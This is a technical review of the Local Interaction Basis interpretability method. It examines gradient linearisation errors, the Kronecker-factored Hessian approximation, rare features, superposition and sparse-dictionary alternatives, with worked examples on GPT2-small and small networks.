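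These results are evidence against saturated attention as the main source of the flat regions, though the experiment changed only the last token. They also suggest that flat regions should affect LIB less than GIB, whose gradients cross more layers.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, replaced the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its value on another input, and compared the resulting change in the model's output (the true effect) with the change the gradient predicted. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. It was 18% for GPT-2 on predicting which name comes next in a sentence.

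Averaging gradients along the path cut that 18% to 3%, but on a factual-recall task in Gemma-2-2B it only reduced the error from 52% to 41%. The gradient underestimated the effect of one GPT-2 head by a factor of 4.4, so the head ranked 27th instead of 7th. $M$ squares gradients, so the same underestimate would reduce an interaction strength by a factor of about 19. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the component, which again favours LIB over GIB.

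Using a gradient matrix also assumes a particular response to mixtures of directions. If $M$ gives two perpendicular directions equal sensitivity and no interaction, a step along an even mixture of them should have the same effect as a step of the same length along either one.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this with large changes in six language models. They built directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, and measured how far they had to push an early activation before the output changed by a set amount. They summarised the results with an exponent $p$, which is 2 when mixtures of directions behave as a gradient matrix predicts. The exponent was about 2 for PCA and random directions and about 2.3 for concept directions.

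With $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% longer than either direction alone. If the same rule held for a mixture of 100 directions, the push would be about 35% longer. The departure is fairly mild when only a few directions are involved.

### How much of LIB's failure this explains

Some evidence fits linearisation as a cause. LIB did best on the photograph networks, which may be almost linear, and better on TinyStories-1M than on the larger GPT2-small. The flat regions that Janiak and colleagues found also became more sharply defined as model size increased. But sample size or superposition could equally explain the difference between the two language models.

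LIB and GIB gave similar results on TinyStories-1M, although GIB's gradients cross many more layers. This is evidence that linearisation errors did not dominate the results. If they had, the two methods should have differed more, unless both missed the same directions.

Better gradients alone would not be enough to make LIB's features interpretable. They could recover some hidden directions, improve the ranking and rotate some axes, but LIB would still return at most one coordinate per dimension, which Bushnaq suspects is too few for language models. Linearisation may therefore explain some of the missing sparsity, but it is unlikely to be why the coordinates were no easier to interpret than principal components.

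To measure the error for each coordinate without computing new gradients, one could rotate the whitened activations to LIB's axes, replace one coordinate's value at a random token with its value from another input, and run the next layer. If the layer is linear, the mean squared change in the next layer's coordinates, summed over coordinates and tokens, is $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the interaction strength. The factor of 2 appears because the difference between two independent draws of a whitened coordinate has variance 2.

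Dividing the measured change by $2\lambda$ gives 1 for a linear layer, about 1,130 for the tanh example and 0.0001 for the oscillation. Measuring this ratio for GPT2-small takes 768 forward passes through a layer per sequence, as many as the backward passes that LIB already needs. The swaps can create unusual combinations of coordinates, so a ratio somewhat different from 1 would be only weak evidence that linearisation matters. Ratios in the hundreds for many of the 768 coordinates would show that it matters far more than the current evidence suggests.

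## What Gram matrices record and what they lose

Even if every gradient measured influence perfectly, LIB would still reduce the activations and gradients to two separate tables of averages. This discards which activations occurred with which gradients on individual inputs. Averaging squares discards more, including most of the information about rare features.

### From the behavioural loss to two matrices

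In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues start from the behavioural loss, which measures how far a network's outputs move when its weights change:

$$L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert y_\theta(x) - y_{\theta^*}(x) \rVert^2.$$

Here $y$ is the output, $\theta^*$ are the trained weights and $\theta$ are any other weights. The loss is zero at $\theta^*$ however badly the network does its task, so $\theta^*$ is always a minimum. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at $\theta^*$, describes how quickly the loss rises for small changes to the weights. If an eigenvector of the Hessian has eigenvalue zero, the weights can move a little along it without changing the outputs, at least to second order.

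Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight from activation $f_j$ to $p_i$, the weighted sum that enters neuron $i$ of the next layer. Raising the weight by a small $\delta$ raises $p_i$ by $\delta f_j$. Output $k$ then changes by $\delta f_j\, \partial y_k / \partial p_i$. Leaving out a constant factor of 2, as the paper does, the Hessian for two weights in the same layer is

$$H_{ij,i'j'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x f_j f_{j'} \sum_k \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_i}\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_{i'}}.$$

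Each entry is the average of a product of two activations and two gradients. This is exact so far. The Hessian of an ordinary training loss has another term involving the network's curvature, but that term is multiplied by the output error, which is zero here.

Between the two hidden layers of the photograph network there are 3,600 weights, so this table has about 13 million entries. Its eigenvectors are patterns over all 3,600 weights, and such a pattern doesn't in general pick out a direction in the layer's activations. To get directions, Bushnaq and colleagues assume that one can average the activation products and the gradient products separately:

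$$H_{ij,i'j'} \approx G_{jj'}\, K_{ii'}, \qquad K_{ii'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \sum_k \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_i}\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_{i'}}.$$

The Gram matrices also omit every Hessian entry that pairs weights from different layers. Each eigenvector of the simplified Hessian then pairs an activation direction with a gradient direction, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. Weights can be free along an eigenvector only if the activations have no component in its activation direction or the gradients have none in its gradient direction.

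GIB measures the influence of the layer's own activations on the output with $M_{\text{raw}} = W^T K W$, which comes from carrying the gradients back through the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues call the two assumptions "strong" and their choice of squared error arbitrary. They say that a measure of the difference between probability distributions may suit language models better. Such a measure would weight the outputs differently in $K$.

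### Free weights that the split hides

Take a network without biases that has two activations and one output:

$$p_1 = f_1 - f_2, \qquad p_2 = f_2 - f_1, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(p_2).$$

The activation is $(1, 0)$ on half of the inputs and $(0, 1)$ on the other half. In the first case only $p_1$ is positive, so the gradient with respect to $(p_1, p_2)$ is $(1, 0)$. In the second case the gradient is $(0, -1)$, so the activation determines the gradient.

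List the four weights in the order $f_1 \to p_1$, $f_2 \to p_1$, $f_1 \to p_2$, $f_2 \to p_2$. The true Hessian and the split one are

$$H = \mathrm{diag}\left(\tfrac12, 0, 0, \tfrac12\right), \qquad G \otimes K = \mathrm{diag}\left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14\right),$$

where $G \otimes K$ is shorthand for the table of all products $G_{jj'}K_{ii'}$. The two zeros are real. The weight from $f_2$ to $p_1$ acts only when $f_2$ is on, and then the ReLU after $p_1$ is off, so the weight could be $-1$ or $-3$. The same goes for the weight from $f_1$ to $p_2$. The split spreads the total of 1 evenly over all four weights, and the freedom disappears. With 60 activations that each have their own gradient, the true Hessian would have 60 non-zero eigenvalues and the split one 3,600.

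This freedom isn't among the three sources of degeneracy that Bushnaq and colleagues list, because the activations are linearly independent, the gradients are too, and the two neurons are never active on the same input.

It also affects the coordinates. With the weights above, the gradient with respect to $(f_1, f_2)$ is $(1, -1)$ on every input, so $M_{\text{raw}}$ has one non-zero eigenvalue and the only surviving axis is the difference $f_1 - f_2$. Now change the free weight from $f_1$ to $p_2$ from $-1$ to $-3$. Every output stays the same, but the gradient on the second half of the inputs becomes $(3, -1)$, and

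$$M_{\text{raw}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading axis turns by 22.5 degrees and a second coordinate appears. A method meant to ignore irrelevant changes in the weights has responded to one. The reason is that $M$ counts the gradient with respect to $f_1$ even on inputs where $f_1$ is zero. (This uses the theory paper's uncentred $G$. LIB's centring would hide the effect in so small an example, because only $f_1 - f_2$ varies, but the effect returns if the activations also vary in size.)

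Treating layers separately can hide freedom as well. If $y = w_2 w_1 x$ with both weights at 1 and $x = \pm 1$, the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero belongs to raising one weight while lowering the other. Without the off-diagonal entries, both eigenvalues are 1. LIB is safe from this particular freedom, because its hidden coordinates don't change when one rescales a layer and adjusts the next weights to compensate.

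### Tests on small networks

The split is older than LIB. Martens and Grosse introduced it as K-FAC, a way to speed up training, in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015). They called it a "major approximation" and doubted that it would be exact under any realistic assumptions.

Martens and Grosse also worked out the error, which for a pair of weights is a sum of third- and fourth-order cumulants of the activations and gradients. Cumulants extend the mean and variance to higher orders, and those of order three and above measure dependence that covariances don't capture. These higher-order cumulants are all zero if the activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian, but Martens and Grosse knew of no argument that they are close to Gaussian in real networks.

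Martens and Grosse ran their test on one small tanh network, partly trained on handwritten digits shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Over the middle four layers, the errors for all pairs of weights added up to 2,894, below the upper limit of 4,135 calculated from the cumulants. The comparison suggests that the cumulants account for the error, but it doesn't show that the error is small. As evidence that the error is small, they relied on pictures of the two matrices, which shared a "coarse structure".

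Their results give less support to treating layers separately. The matrix was not close to block-diagonal: its entries for pairs of different layers were not negligible. Only its inverse was roughly block-diagonal, and the inverse is what a training method needs. The inverse is largest in the directions where the matrix is smallest, so the directions with little influence may stay within single layers while the influential ones spread over several. That would suit LIB when it discards directions, but not when it ranks the strong ones.

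Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured each approximation separately. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,797 images of digits and checked how well the inverse of each simplified matrix undid the true Hessian. In a network of depth 8, the steps from the exact matrix to K-FAC contributed these shares of the total error:

| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
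|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the network's own curvature | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| Treat layers separately | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| Use paired activation and gradient directions | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% |
| Use products of the two sets of eigenvalues | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% |

The top row doesn't concern LIB, because the behavioural loss has no such term at its minimum. The error in the last row is usually the largest, but it affects only the eigenvalues. For LIB, it corresponds to a wrong ranking. One can correct it by keeping the directions and measuring the average squared gradient along each of them. The error in the row above is more serious, because it means that the true eigenvectors are not pairs of an activation direction and a gradient direction, and rescaling cannot fix that. Hong and colleagues found that this mismatch grew with depth, as did the share of the error from treating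 layers separately. They did not test transformers, and they warn that the ordering of the methods may not carry over to larger models.

### The split in language models

People still use the split on language models. *Under the Influence* (2026) fits K-FAC to every linear layer of a language model except the output head, to trace the model's behaviour back to its training examples. *FastKron* (2026) uses the same two factors to round weights to fewer bits. Its loss measures the distortion between the original and rounded models, much as the behavioural loss does.

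Transformers need another simplification, according to *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026). A weight acts on every token, so the exact Hessian has terms that pair one token with another, and the split has to drop them. The split is therefore likely to be less accurate when tokens interact in the loss. LIB's sum over pairs of positions keeps the influence of one token on another, but not these Hessian terms.

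*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) comes closest to a recent measurement. It compares tasks by how similar their weight-gradient matrices are in a model's last linear layer, with and without the split. On the image model ViT-B/16, the similarity computed from the split was negatively correlated with the exact one. The test compares tasks, not directions within one matrix, but it shows that the part that the split discards can reverse a ranking.

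Sweeney also tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on tasks that share the same prompt and differ only in which word counts as the label. The activations are identical across these tasks, so a method that used only activations picked the best task to learn from 20% of the time, which is chance. A method that kept activations, errors and their pairing picked it 66.7% of the time. This shows that activations are not enough, but LIB already uses gradients as well, so the image-model result is better evidence about the split.

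Nobody appears to have published the size of the split's error in the hidden layers of a language model. Anyone with a finished LIB could estimate part of it without computing new kinds of gradient. They would multiply each coordinate's squared value by the sum of its squared gradients over the next layer's coordinates, then average the product over the data. A LIB coordinate has variance $\lambda$ and mean squared gradient 1, so the average should be $\lambda$ if the split holds. A much smaller average means the coordinate is active mostly when it has no effect on the next layer, and a much larger one means it affects the next layer only when it is active.

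### Rare features and outliers

A Gram matrix weights a feature by how often it occurs times the square of its size. Suppose one feature has size 10 on one token in 10,000 and is zero otherwise, so its variance is about $100 / 10{,}000 = 0.01$. Another is present on every token and switches between $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, which gives it a variance of 0.25. The rare feature counts 25 times less, although it is 20 times larger when it appears. (In the theory paper's uncentred $G$, even a feature that always equals 0.5 would count this much.)

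Whitening removes this difference, but the final rescaling restores it, and averaging activations and gradients separately can make it far larger. Suppose the neurons that read the rare feature respond only when it is present, with gradient 1, and that the common feature always has gradient 1. The rare feature's mean squared gradient is then $1/10{,}000$, so its interaction strength is $0.01 \times 0.0001 = 10^{-6}$, compared with 0.25 for the common feature. LIB's strengths therefore differ by a factor of 250,000, whereas averaging the products would give a factor of 25. In the test just described, the rare feature's average would be 10,000 times $\lambda$.

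Language models plausibly have many features like this, such as ones for particular names or topics. The split is exact when activations and gradients are independent, but the rare feature's gradient depends on whether the feature is present. In K-FAC's setting, the split is also exact when activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian, but the rare feature is far from Gaussian. Its average fourth power is 10,000 times its squared variance, compared with 3 times for a Gaussian variable.

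Very large values have the opposite effect. At size 50, the rare feature would have the same variance as the common one, and at size 100 it would have four times as much, so a few extreme tokens alone can determine an axis. Bushnaq and colleagues raise a similar concern about interpreting a coordinate from the texts that give it its most extreme values, since outliers in the dataset could dominate those examples without reflecting what the coordinate means. For coordinate 109, which appears to detect "Hawk", they suggest looking at more examples from the middle of the range and writing prompts to test the interpretation.

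Second moments also don't show whether features are active one at a time or together. For example, at the four points $(\pm 1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 1)$, exactly one coordinate is active on each input. Rotating the points by 45 degrees gives $(\pm 0.71, \pm 0.71)$, where both coordinates are always active. The Gram matrix is $\tfrac12 I$ in both cases. If the two directions are equally influential, $M$ doesn't distinguish the cases either, and LIB's axes are arbitrary. The average fourth power of the first coordinate does distinguish them, at 0.5 before the rotation and 0.25 after. Methods that look for sparse activations use this kind of information, but LIB discards it when it reduces the activations to a Gram matrix.

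### Why position comes first in GPT-2

Such averages favour features that vary on every token and affect much of what follows. The best example in GPT2-small is a token's position in the text. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, position explains about 97% of the variance of the first four LIB coordinates at the start of block 6, and the result is similar in most other layers. The first coordinate marks the opening token, the second rises steadily along the sequence, and the third and fourth are waves that together trace a helix. An earlier researcher had found this helix in GPT-2.

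These are real features, and LIB should find them. Attention often depends on where a token is, and in the interaction graph the first two coordinates connect strongly to most of the attention layer's outputs. But PCA finds the same four directions without any gradients, so they are not evidence for the second step. We can also infer little from their prominence about the other 764 dimensions, which must contain most of the information about language.

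### One rotation for every input

LIB uses a single rotation per layer for the whole dataset, but the directions that give the sparsest interactions can differ from one input to the next. Suppose that on half of the inputs $J^T J = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, and on the other half the same matrix is rotated by 45 degrees. The average is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3.25 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & 1.75 \end{pmatrix},$$

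whose axes lie 22.5 degrees from the best axes of either half. The compromise suits none of the inputs.

$M$ also records how strongly a direction affects the next layer, but not which next-layer coordinates it affects. Applying a different rotation to the next layer's coordinates on each input would change each $J$ but not $J^T J$, so $M$ would stay the same. $M$ can therefore be the same for two directions that always feed separate next-layer coordinates and two that feed a different mixture on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues took the idea of flattening all the Jacobians into one table from a standard extension of SVD to tables with more than two indices. They describe the result as a guess at the best basis for the full dataset, and have not proved that it gives the sparsest interactions.

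### Where averaged gradients capture learned features

There is good evidence that averaged gradient products contain a lot of what a network has learned. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues studied the average gradient outer product in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). For several outputs, this is the average of $J^T J$, which is GIB's $M_{\text{raw}}$. They proposed that in a trained network it is proportional to $W^T W$, where $W$ holds the weights that read the layer, so the weights would amplify each direction according to its influence on the output.

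They proved this only for special cases, such as training one layer that starts from zero, but it held fairly well in their experiments. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For the first layer of networks that classified photographs of faces, the correlation ranged from 0.970 to 0.998 over four tasks.

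Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the matrix to examine a network trained to recognise lipstick, and found that the averaged gradients unexpectedly highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.7%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2%. The researchers then gave the same matrix to kernel machines, an older kind of model that doesn't learn features of its own. These reached state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks covering more than 150 tabular datasets.

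So $M$ is a good guide to which parts of the input matter. These experiments don't settle whether each of its eigenvectors is a separate feature, because they compare whole matrices or look at the top eigenvector. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues had less success interpreting the leading axis of their neutrino network, which matched no concept they could name. The networks in the 2022 study were also all fully connected, the type on which LIB did best.

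The matrix $M_{\text{raw}} = W^T K W$ is proportional to $W^T W$ whenever $K$ is a multiple of the identity. In a network where the proposed match is close, one could estimate GIB's second matrix from the weights alone, without any backward passes.

### Do trained gradients follow the principal components?

On GPT2-small, the LIB coordinates were no easier to interpret than principal components. This may be because training aligns the gradients with the directions in which activations vary, leaving little for the second step to change. The evidence for this hypothesis comes from a study with a different purpose.

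In *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) look for a more efficient way to estimate gradients by adding noise to activations and observing the output. Each gradient descent update to a weight matrix is the outer product of an error vector and an activation vector, so the rows of the learned change lie in the span of past activations. The Jacobian's rows are linear combinations of the weight matrix's rows, so they should lie in the same span, apart from what remains of the random starting weights.

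In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a fairly small number of principal components came to explain a large share of the Jacobian's variance over 100 epochs. Networks trained much better with noise restricted to those components than with noise in all directions, and on CIFAR-10 the restricted noise came close to exact gradients.

That is weaker than what the hypothesis requires. If the gradients only lie in the same subspace as the leading components, LIB can still rotate freely within it. The two bases coincide, up to order and scale, only if the gradients also share the components' individual axes. Kang and colleagues also found that capturing the Jacobian takes substantially more components than capturing the activations, and that low-variance components account for a much larger share of the Jacobian's variance than of the activations' variance. They also measured gradients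 to the network's output, which corresponds to GIB.

LIB's own results count against the argument about gradient descent. LIB improved on PCA most clearly in the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, where the argument applies just as well. In the modular-addition networks, some principal components varied a lot but had no effect on later layers.

A steep drop in variance from one component to the next would make the leading axes look alike even without any alignment. Suppose that, in the coordinates of two principal components,

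$$M_{\text{raw}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose own axes lie 45 degrees from the components. Whitening multiplies each entry by the two standard deviations involved. How far LIB then rotates depends on the variances:

| Variances of the two components | LIB's rotation away from PCA |
|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | 2.9 degrees |
| 9 and 1 | 10.3 degrees |
| 1.1 and 1 | 42.3 degrees |

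Delisle and Tan found that a single principal component holds nearly all of the variance in GPT-2's middle layers, so LIB's leading coordinate in those layers would be close to that component almost regardless of the gradients. LIB should heavily mix the lower-variance components, where neighbouring components have similar variances. If the resulting coordinates are as hard to interpret as the principal components, that is probably because neither set matches the features, not because the two sets are the same.

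Inspecting the matrix $V$ from the second step would settle most of this. If training aligns the axes, each row of $V$ should have one entry near 1 or $-1$ and the rest near zero, including in the middle of the spectrum. As a control, one could rotate $M_{\text{raw}}$ at random before whitening and recompute $V$. Any similarity to PCA that remains comes from the variances alone.

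## Whether a layer has no more features than dimensions

GPT2-small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so LIB can return at most 768 coordinates for it. If the model represents more features than that, some coordinates must mix several of them, no matter how accurate the gradients or how large the sample. Bushnaq and colleagues knowingly accepted this risk to keep the theory simple and to try an approach different from the rest of the field's. They also mentioned intermediate cases, where a layer packs many sparse features into one part of its space and keeps a few dense ones in another part, which has at least as many dimensions as dense features.

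### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$u_1 = (1, 0), \qquad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Exactly one feature is active on each input, each feature is active a third of the time, and the activation vector $f$ is the active feature's direction. The next layer has one ReLU per feature and computes $g_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_k \cdot f)$. When feature 1 is active, the three weighted sums are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so only the first ReLU has a nonzero output. The network therefore separates three features perfectly using two dimensions.

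The activations have mean zero. On an input with feature $k$ active, only $g_k$ responds, with gradient $u_k$, so the two Gram matrices come out identical:

$$G = \frac13 \sum_k u_k u_k^T = \tfrac12 I, \qquad M_{\text{raw}} = \frac13 \sum_k u_k u_k^T = \tfrac12 I.$$

Whitening multiplies the activations by $\sqrt2$, which gives $M = \tfrac14 I$. Every rotation leaves this matrix unchanged, so every rotation is an equally valid $V$. Because the interaction strengths are equal, chance variation in the sample determines the axes. If feature 1 appeared in 34% of the inputs and the others in 33% each, the leading axis would point along $u_1$. If feature 1 appeared in 32% and the others in 34% each, the leading axis would be perpendicular to $u_1$, with positive values for feature 2, negative values for feature 3 and zero for feature 1.

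No rotation would help, because a coordinate that responds to a single feature needs an axis perpendicular to the other two feature directions, and no line in the plane is perpendicular to both. The best axis runs along $u_1$ and gives the three features the values $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The perpendicular axis gives them $0$, $0.87$ and $-0.87$. The three ReLUs then need five connections from these two coordinates, and would need six at most other angles. If the three features were the nodes of the graph, three connections would be enough.

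The activations contain enough information to find the features. Along an axis at angle $\theta$ from $u_1$, the average cube of the coordinate is $\cos(3\theta)/4$, which peaks at the three feature directions. The average fourth power, which separated features from mixtures in the previous section's example, is the same at every angle. So is the average square, the only one of these statistics that LIB keeps.

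### Thousands of sparse features

Larger layers behave similarly. Suppose 768 dimensions hold 7,680 features along random directions, all independent, equally common and equally large. The covariance of the activations is proportional to $\sum_k u_k u_k^T$, where $u_k$ is the direction of feature $k$. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, its eigenvalues run from about 0.47 to 1.73 times their average. With 76,800 features, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.21. As the number of features grows, the PCA spectrum flattens and less distinguishes the principal components from any other set of axes.

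Adding gradients doesn't help if each feature has its own ReLU in the next layer that switches on only when the feature is present. $M_{\text{raw}}$ is then proportional to the same sum as $G$, so the two matrices have the same eigenvectors. The second step doesn't rotate the coordinates, and the LIB coordinates are the principal components, rescaled. On GPT2-small, the LIB coordinates did look much like the principal components.

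Each coordinate would also be very hard to interpret. A random direction in 768 dimensions has a typical overlap of 0.036 with any axis, and even the best-aligned of the 7,680 features would have only about 2% of its variance along that axis. A coordinate would be highest on texts where many small contributions happen to add up.

Delisle and Tan found that one principal component dominates GPT-2's middle layers and that token position takes up the next few coordinates. The flat picture can apply at most to the remaining coordinates, and features in a real model differ in size and frequency. The in-between case, with a few dense features beside many sparse ones, fits GPT2-small rather well, since LIB found the dense positional features and few other interpretable ones.

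### How firm the diagnosis is

Bushnaq and colleagues speculate at the end of their paper that the assumption of a linear basis with no more features than dimensions is at fault. In the comments on the web summary, Bushnaq's "best guess" was that sparse, overcomplete representations are real, so no set of perpendicular axes will decompose a language model well in general.

Bushnaq and colleagues had several reasons to doubt that a layer has no more features than dimensions. LIB worked on small networks but gave disappointing results on language models, where one would expect more features. Other groups had already published readable features from sparse autoencoders, and Bushnaq and colleagues found such features easier to interpret than their own. The main rival explanation for the disappointing results was that gradients saturate, which they thought less likely after trying gradients along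 a whole path.

None of this tests the assumption directly. The algebra implies that superposition would break LIB, but the conclusion that it did so on GPT2-small is an inference by elimination. Language models also differ from the networks trained on photographs in size, depth, attention and the amount of data per dimension, and any of these could have hurt LIB. The published experiments include no network with a known number of features in superposition. Such networks are quick to train, and running LIB on a series of them, from fewer features than dimensions to many more, would show how quickly the method degrades.

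### Sparse dictionaries and their faults

Most of the evidence for superposition comes from sparse dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders. A dictionary can have far more entries than the layer has dimensions, and each input uses only a few of them. A dictionary with three entries would recover the three features above. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sparse autoencoders were extracting features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

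The same survey also describes their failures. Some entries never activate, others duplicate each other, and larger dictionaries split one feature into several narrower ones. Different training runs also produce different features. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are among the methods that can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. One possible reason is that text is itself a mixture of many sparse components, and random weights largely preserve the mixture. If so, a readable dictionary would be evidence about the text more than about the network.

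*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post written at Apollo Research in January 2025, generalizes this worry. It argues that methods looking at one layer's activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations instead of the features the model uses in its computations. The post lists joint PCA of activations and gradients, which is what LIB does, among the techniques that use more of the model's structure. Three of its examples show where using this structure helps and where LIB's limit of one feature per dimension is a problem.

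In the first, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four entries learns the four combinations, because one active entry per input is sparser than two. Let the two numbers be $c = \pm 1$ for colour and $s = \pm 1$ for shape, with all combinations equally common, and let the next layer compute $2c$ and $s$. Then $G = I$ and $M = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, and LIB returns colour and shape. (If the next layer used them equally strongly, LIB would be stuck again.)

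In the second, ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer reads a single combination of the ten. Nothing in the activations alone picks out that combination, but its gradient is the same on every input, so $M$ has one non-zero eigenvalue and LIB returns exactly the right direction. A commenter on the post did much the same with a PCA of the gradients.

The third packs many such circuits into 40,000 neurons. These compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each, and write the results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. The map to the residual stream is linear, so $M$ has at most 10,000 non-zero eigenvalues, and LIB returns at most 10,000 coordinates, or one for every eight functions.

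The post also notes that sparse autoencoders trained on the input to GPT2-small's first block find a large set of features that tile the model's encoding of position. That encoding is a smooth curve, and according to the post, no set of sparse, discrete features can properly represent it. Four dense LIB coordinates describe it better.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* goes further and argues that the features a model computes with need not form a basis or a dictionary for its activations at all. Interpretability researchers often assume that they do, and also that a feature is a single number and that a linear projection can approximately recover it. The note treats these as separate assumptions, and both LIB and ordinary sparse autoencoders make all three.

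### The evidence from neurons

The strongest recent case against superposition comes from work on individual neurons. Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, the early image network behind the best-known examples of superposition. One circuit appeared to store a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit, now writes that "nothing reads that combination" and knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

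When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network has several for different kinds. If superposition were the explanation, a network short of neurons would instead combine unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

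For language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new roles from old ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. The summary also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

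In a follow-up study, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of one language model's neuron activations to zero on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had a language model write descriptions of neurons, and a second model used the descriptions to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models with the same allowance of 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary (dense) models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the count per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A short description of each neuron is less useful when hundreds of thousands of them contribute to one prediction.

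These results weaken the argument for superposition among the neurons of an MLP layer. The success of sparse autoencoders on MLP layers used to count as evidence for it, but Arora and colleagues get equally sparse circuits from the neurons themselves, and a layer has exactly as many neurons as dimensions.

But LIB's language-model results concern the residual stream, where the same findings suggest there are more features than dimensions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. GPT2-small has 36,864 MLP neurons and a 768-dimensional stream, or 48 vectors per dimension. If most neurons have their own meaning, their vectors cannot all have separate axes.

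That doesn't prove that the stream has more features than dimensions, because neurons can share a concept. In their companion piece, Shone and Dunlap describe one neuron that adds the token "John" both for the password tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Many neurons with different triggers could likewise share a smaller set of concepts. Some sharing must happen in the largest Gemma 3 model, because a stream a few thousand numbers wide cannot carry 286,000 independent values at once. The neuron studies make a large number of features plausible but don't prove it, and nobody has yet counted the features in the stream.

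### Whether clean neurons would rescue LIB

If Cammarata is right that the neurons of an MLP layer are its features, then the layer has no more features than dimensions, as LIB assumes. LIB can still return the wrong coordinates for that layer.

The cause is a property that Bushnaq and colleagues built in on purpose. LIB gives the same coordinates after any invertible change of a layer's basis, so it cannot know which directions were the neurons. Take two clean neurons with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, perhaps because one responds to cats and the other to animals in general. Let the next layer read each of them separately with weight 1, so that $M_{\text{raw}} = I$. Whitening then gives

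$$M = D = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the finished coordinates are $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt2$. Two readable neurons went in and two mixtures came out. LIB's coordinates have to be uncorrelated, and the features "cat" and "animal" are correlated, so no change to the gradients could make LIB return both neurons.

The method would also keep too few coordinates at the MLP neurons of GPT2-small. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, but the map from them back to the residual stream is linear with 768 outputs. A cut at the neurons would therefore keep at most 768 coordinates, even though it also includes the residual stream. The published experiments on GPT2-small did not make a cut there.

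Clean neurons would therefore make LIB unnecessary in MLP layers. A method that used them would have to keep the neuron axes, where the non-linear function acts on one number at a time, and give up the invariance that motivated LIB.

### Decomposing the weights

The LIB paper ends with a plan to extend the method to overcomplete bases using sparse coding. Two of the LIB developers, Bushnaq and Dan Braun, instead worked with others on splitting a network's weights into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, each input must need as few of them as possible, and each part must be simple.

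Their first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), dropped two of LIB's assumptions. It put no limit on the number of parts, so it could handle small test networks with features in superposition. It also estimated which parts mattered for each input, whereas LIB uses averages over the whole dataset. But it still relied on gradients to estimate importance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) criticizes APD for this, for its memory use (every part was as large as the network), and for requiring the number of parts an input uses to be known in advance.

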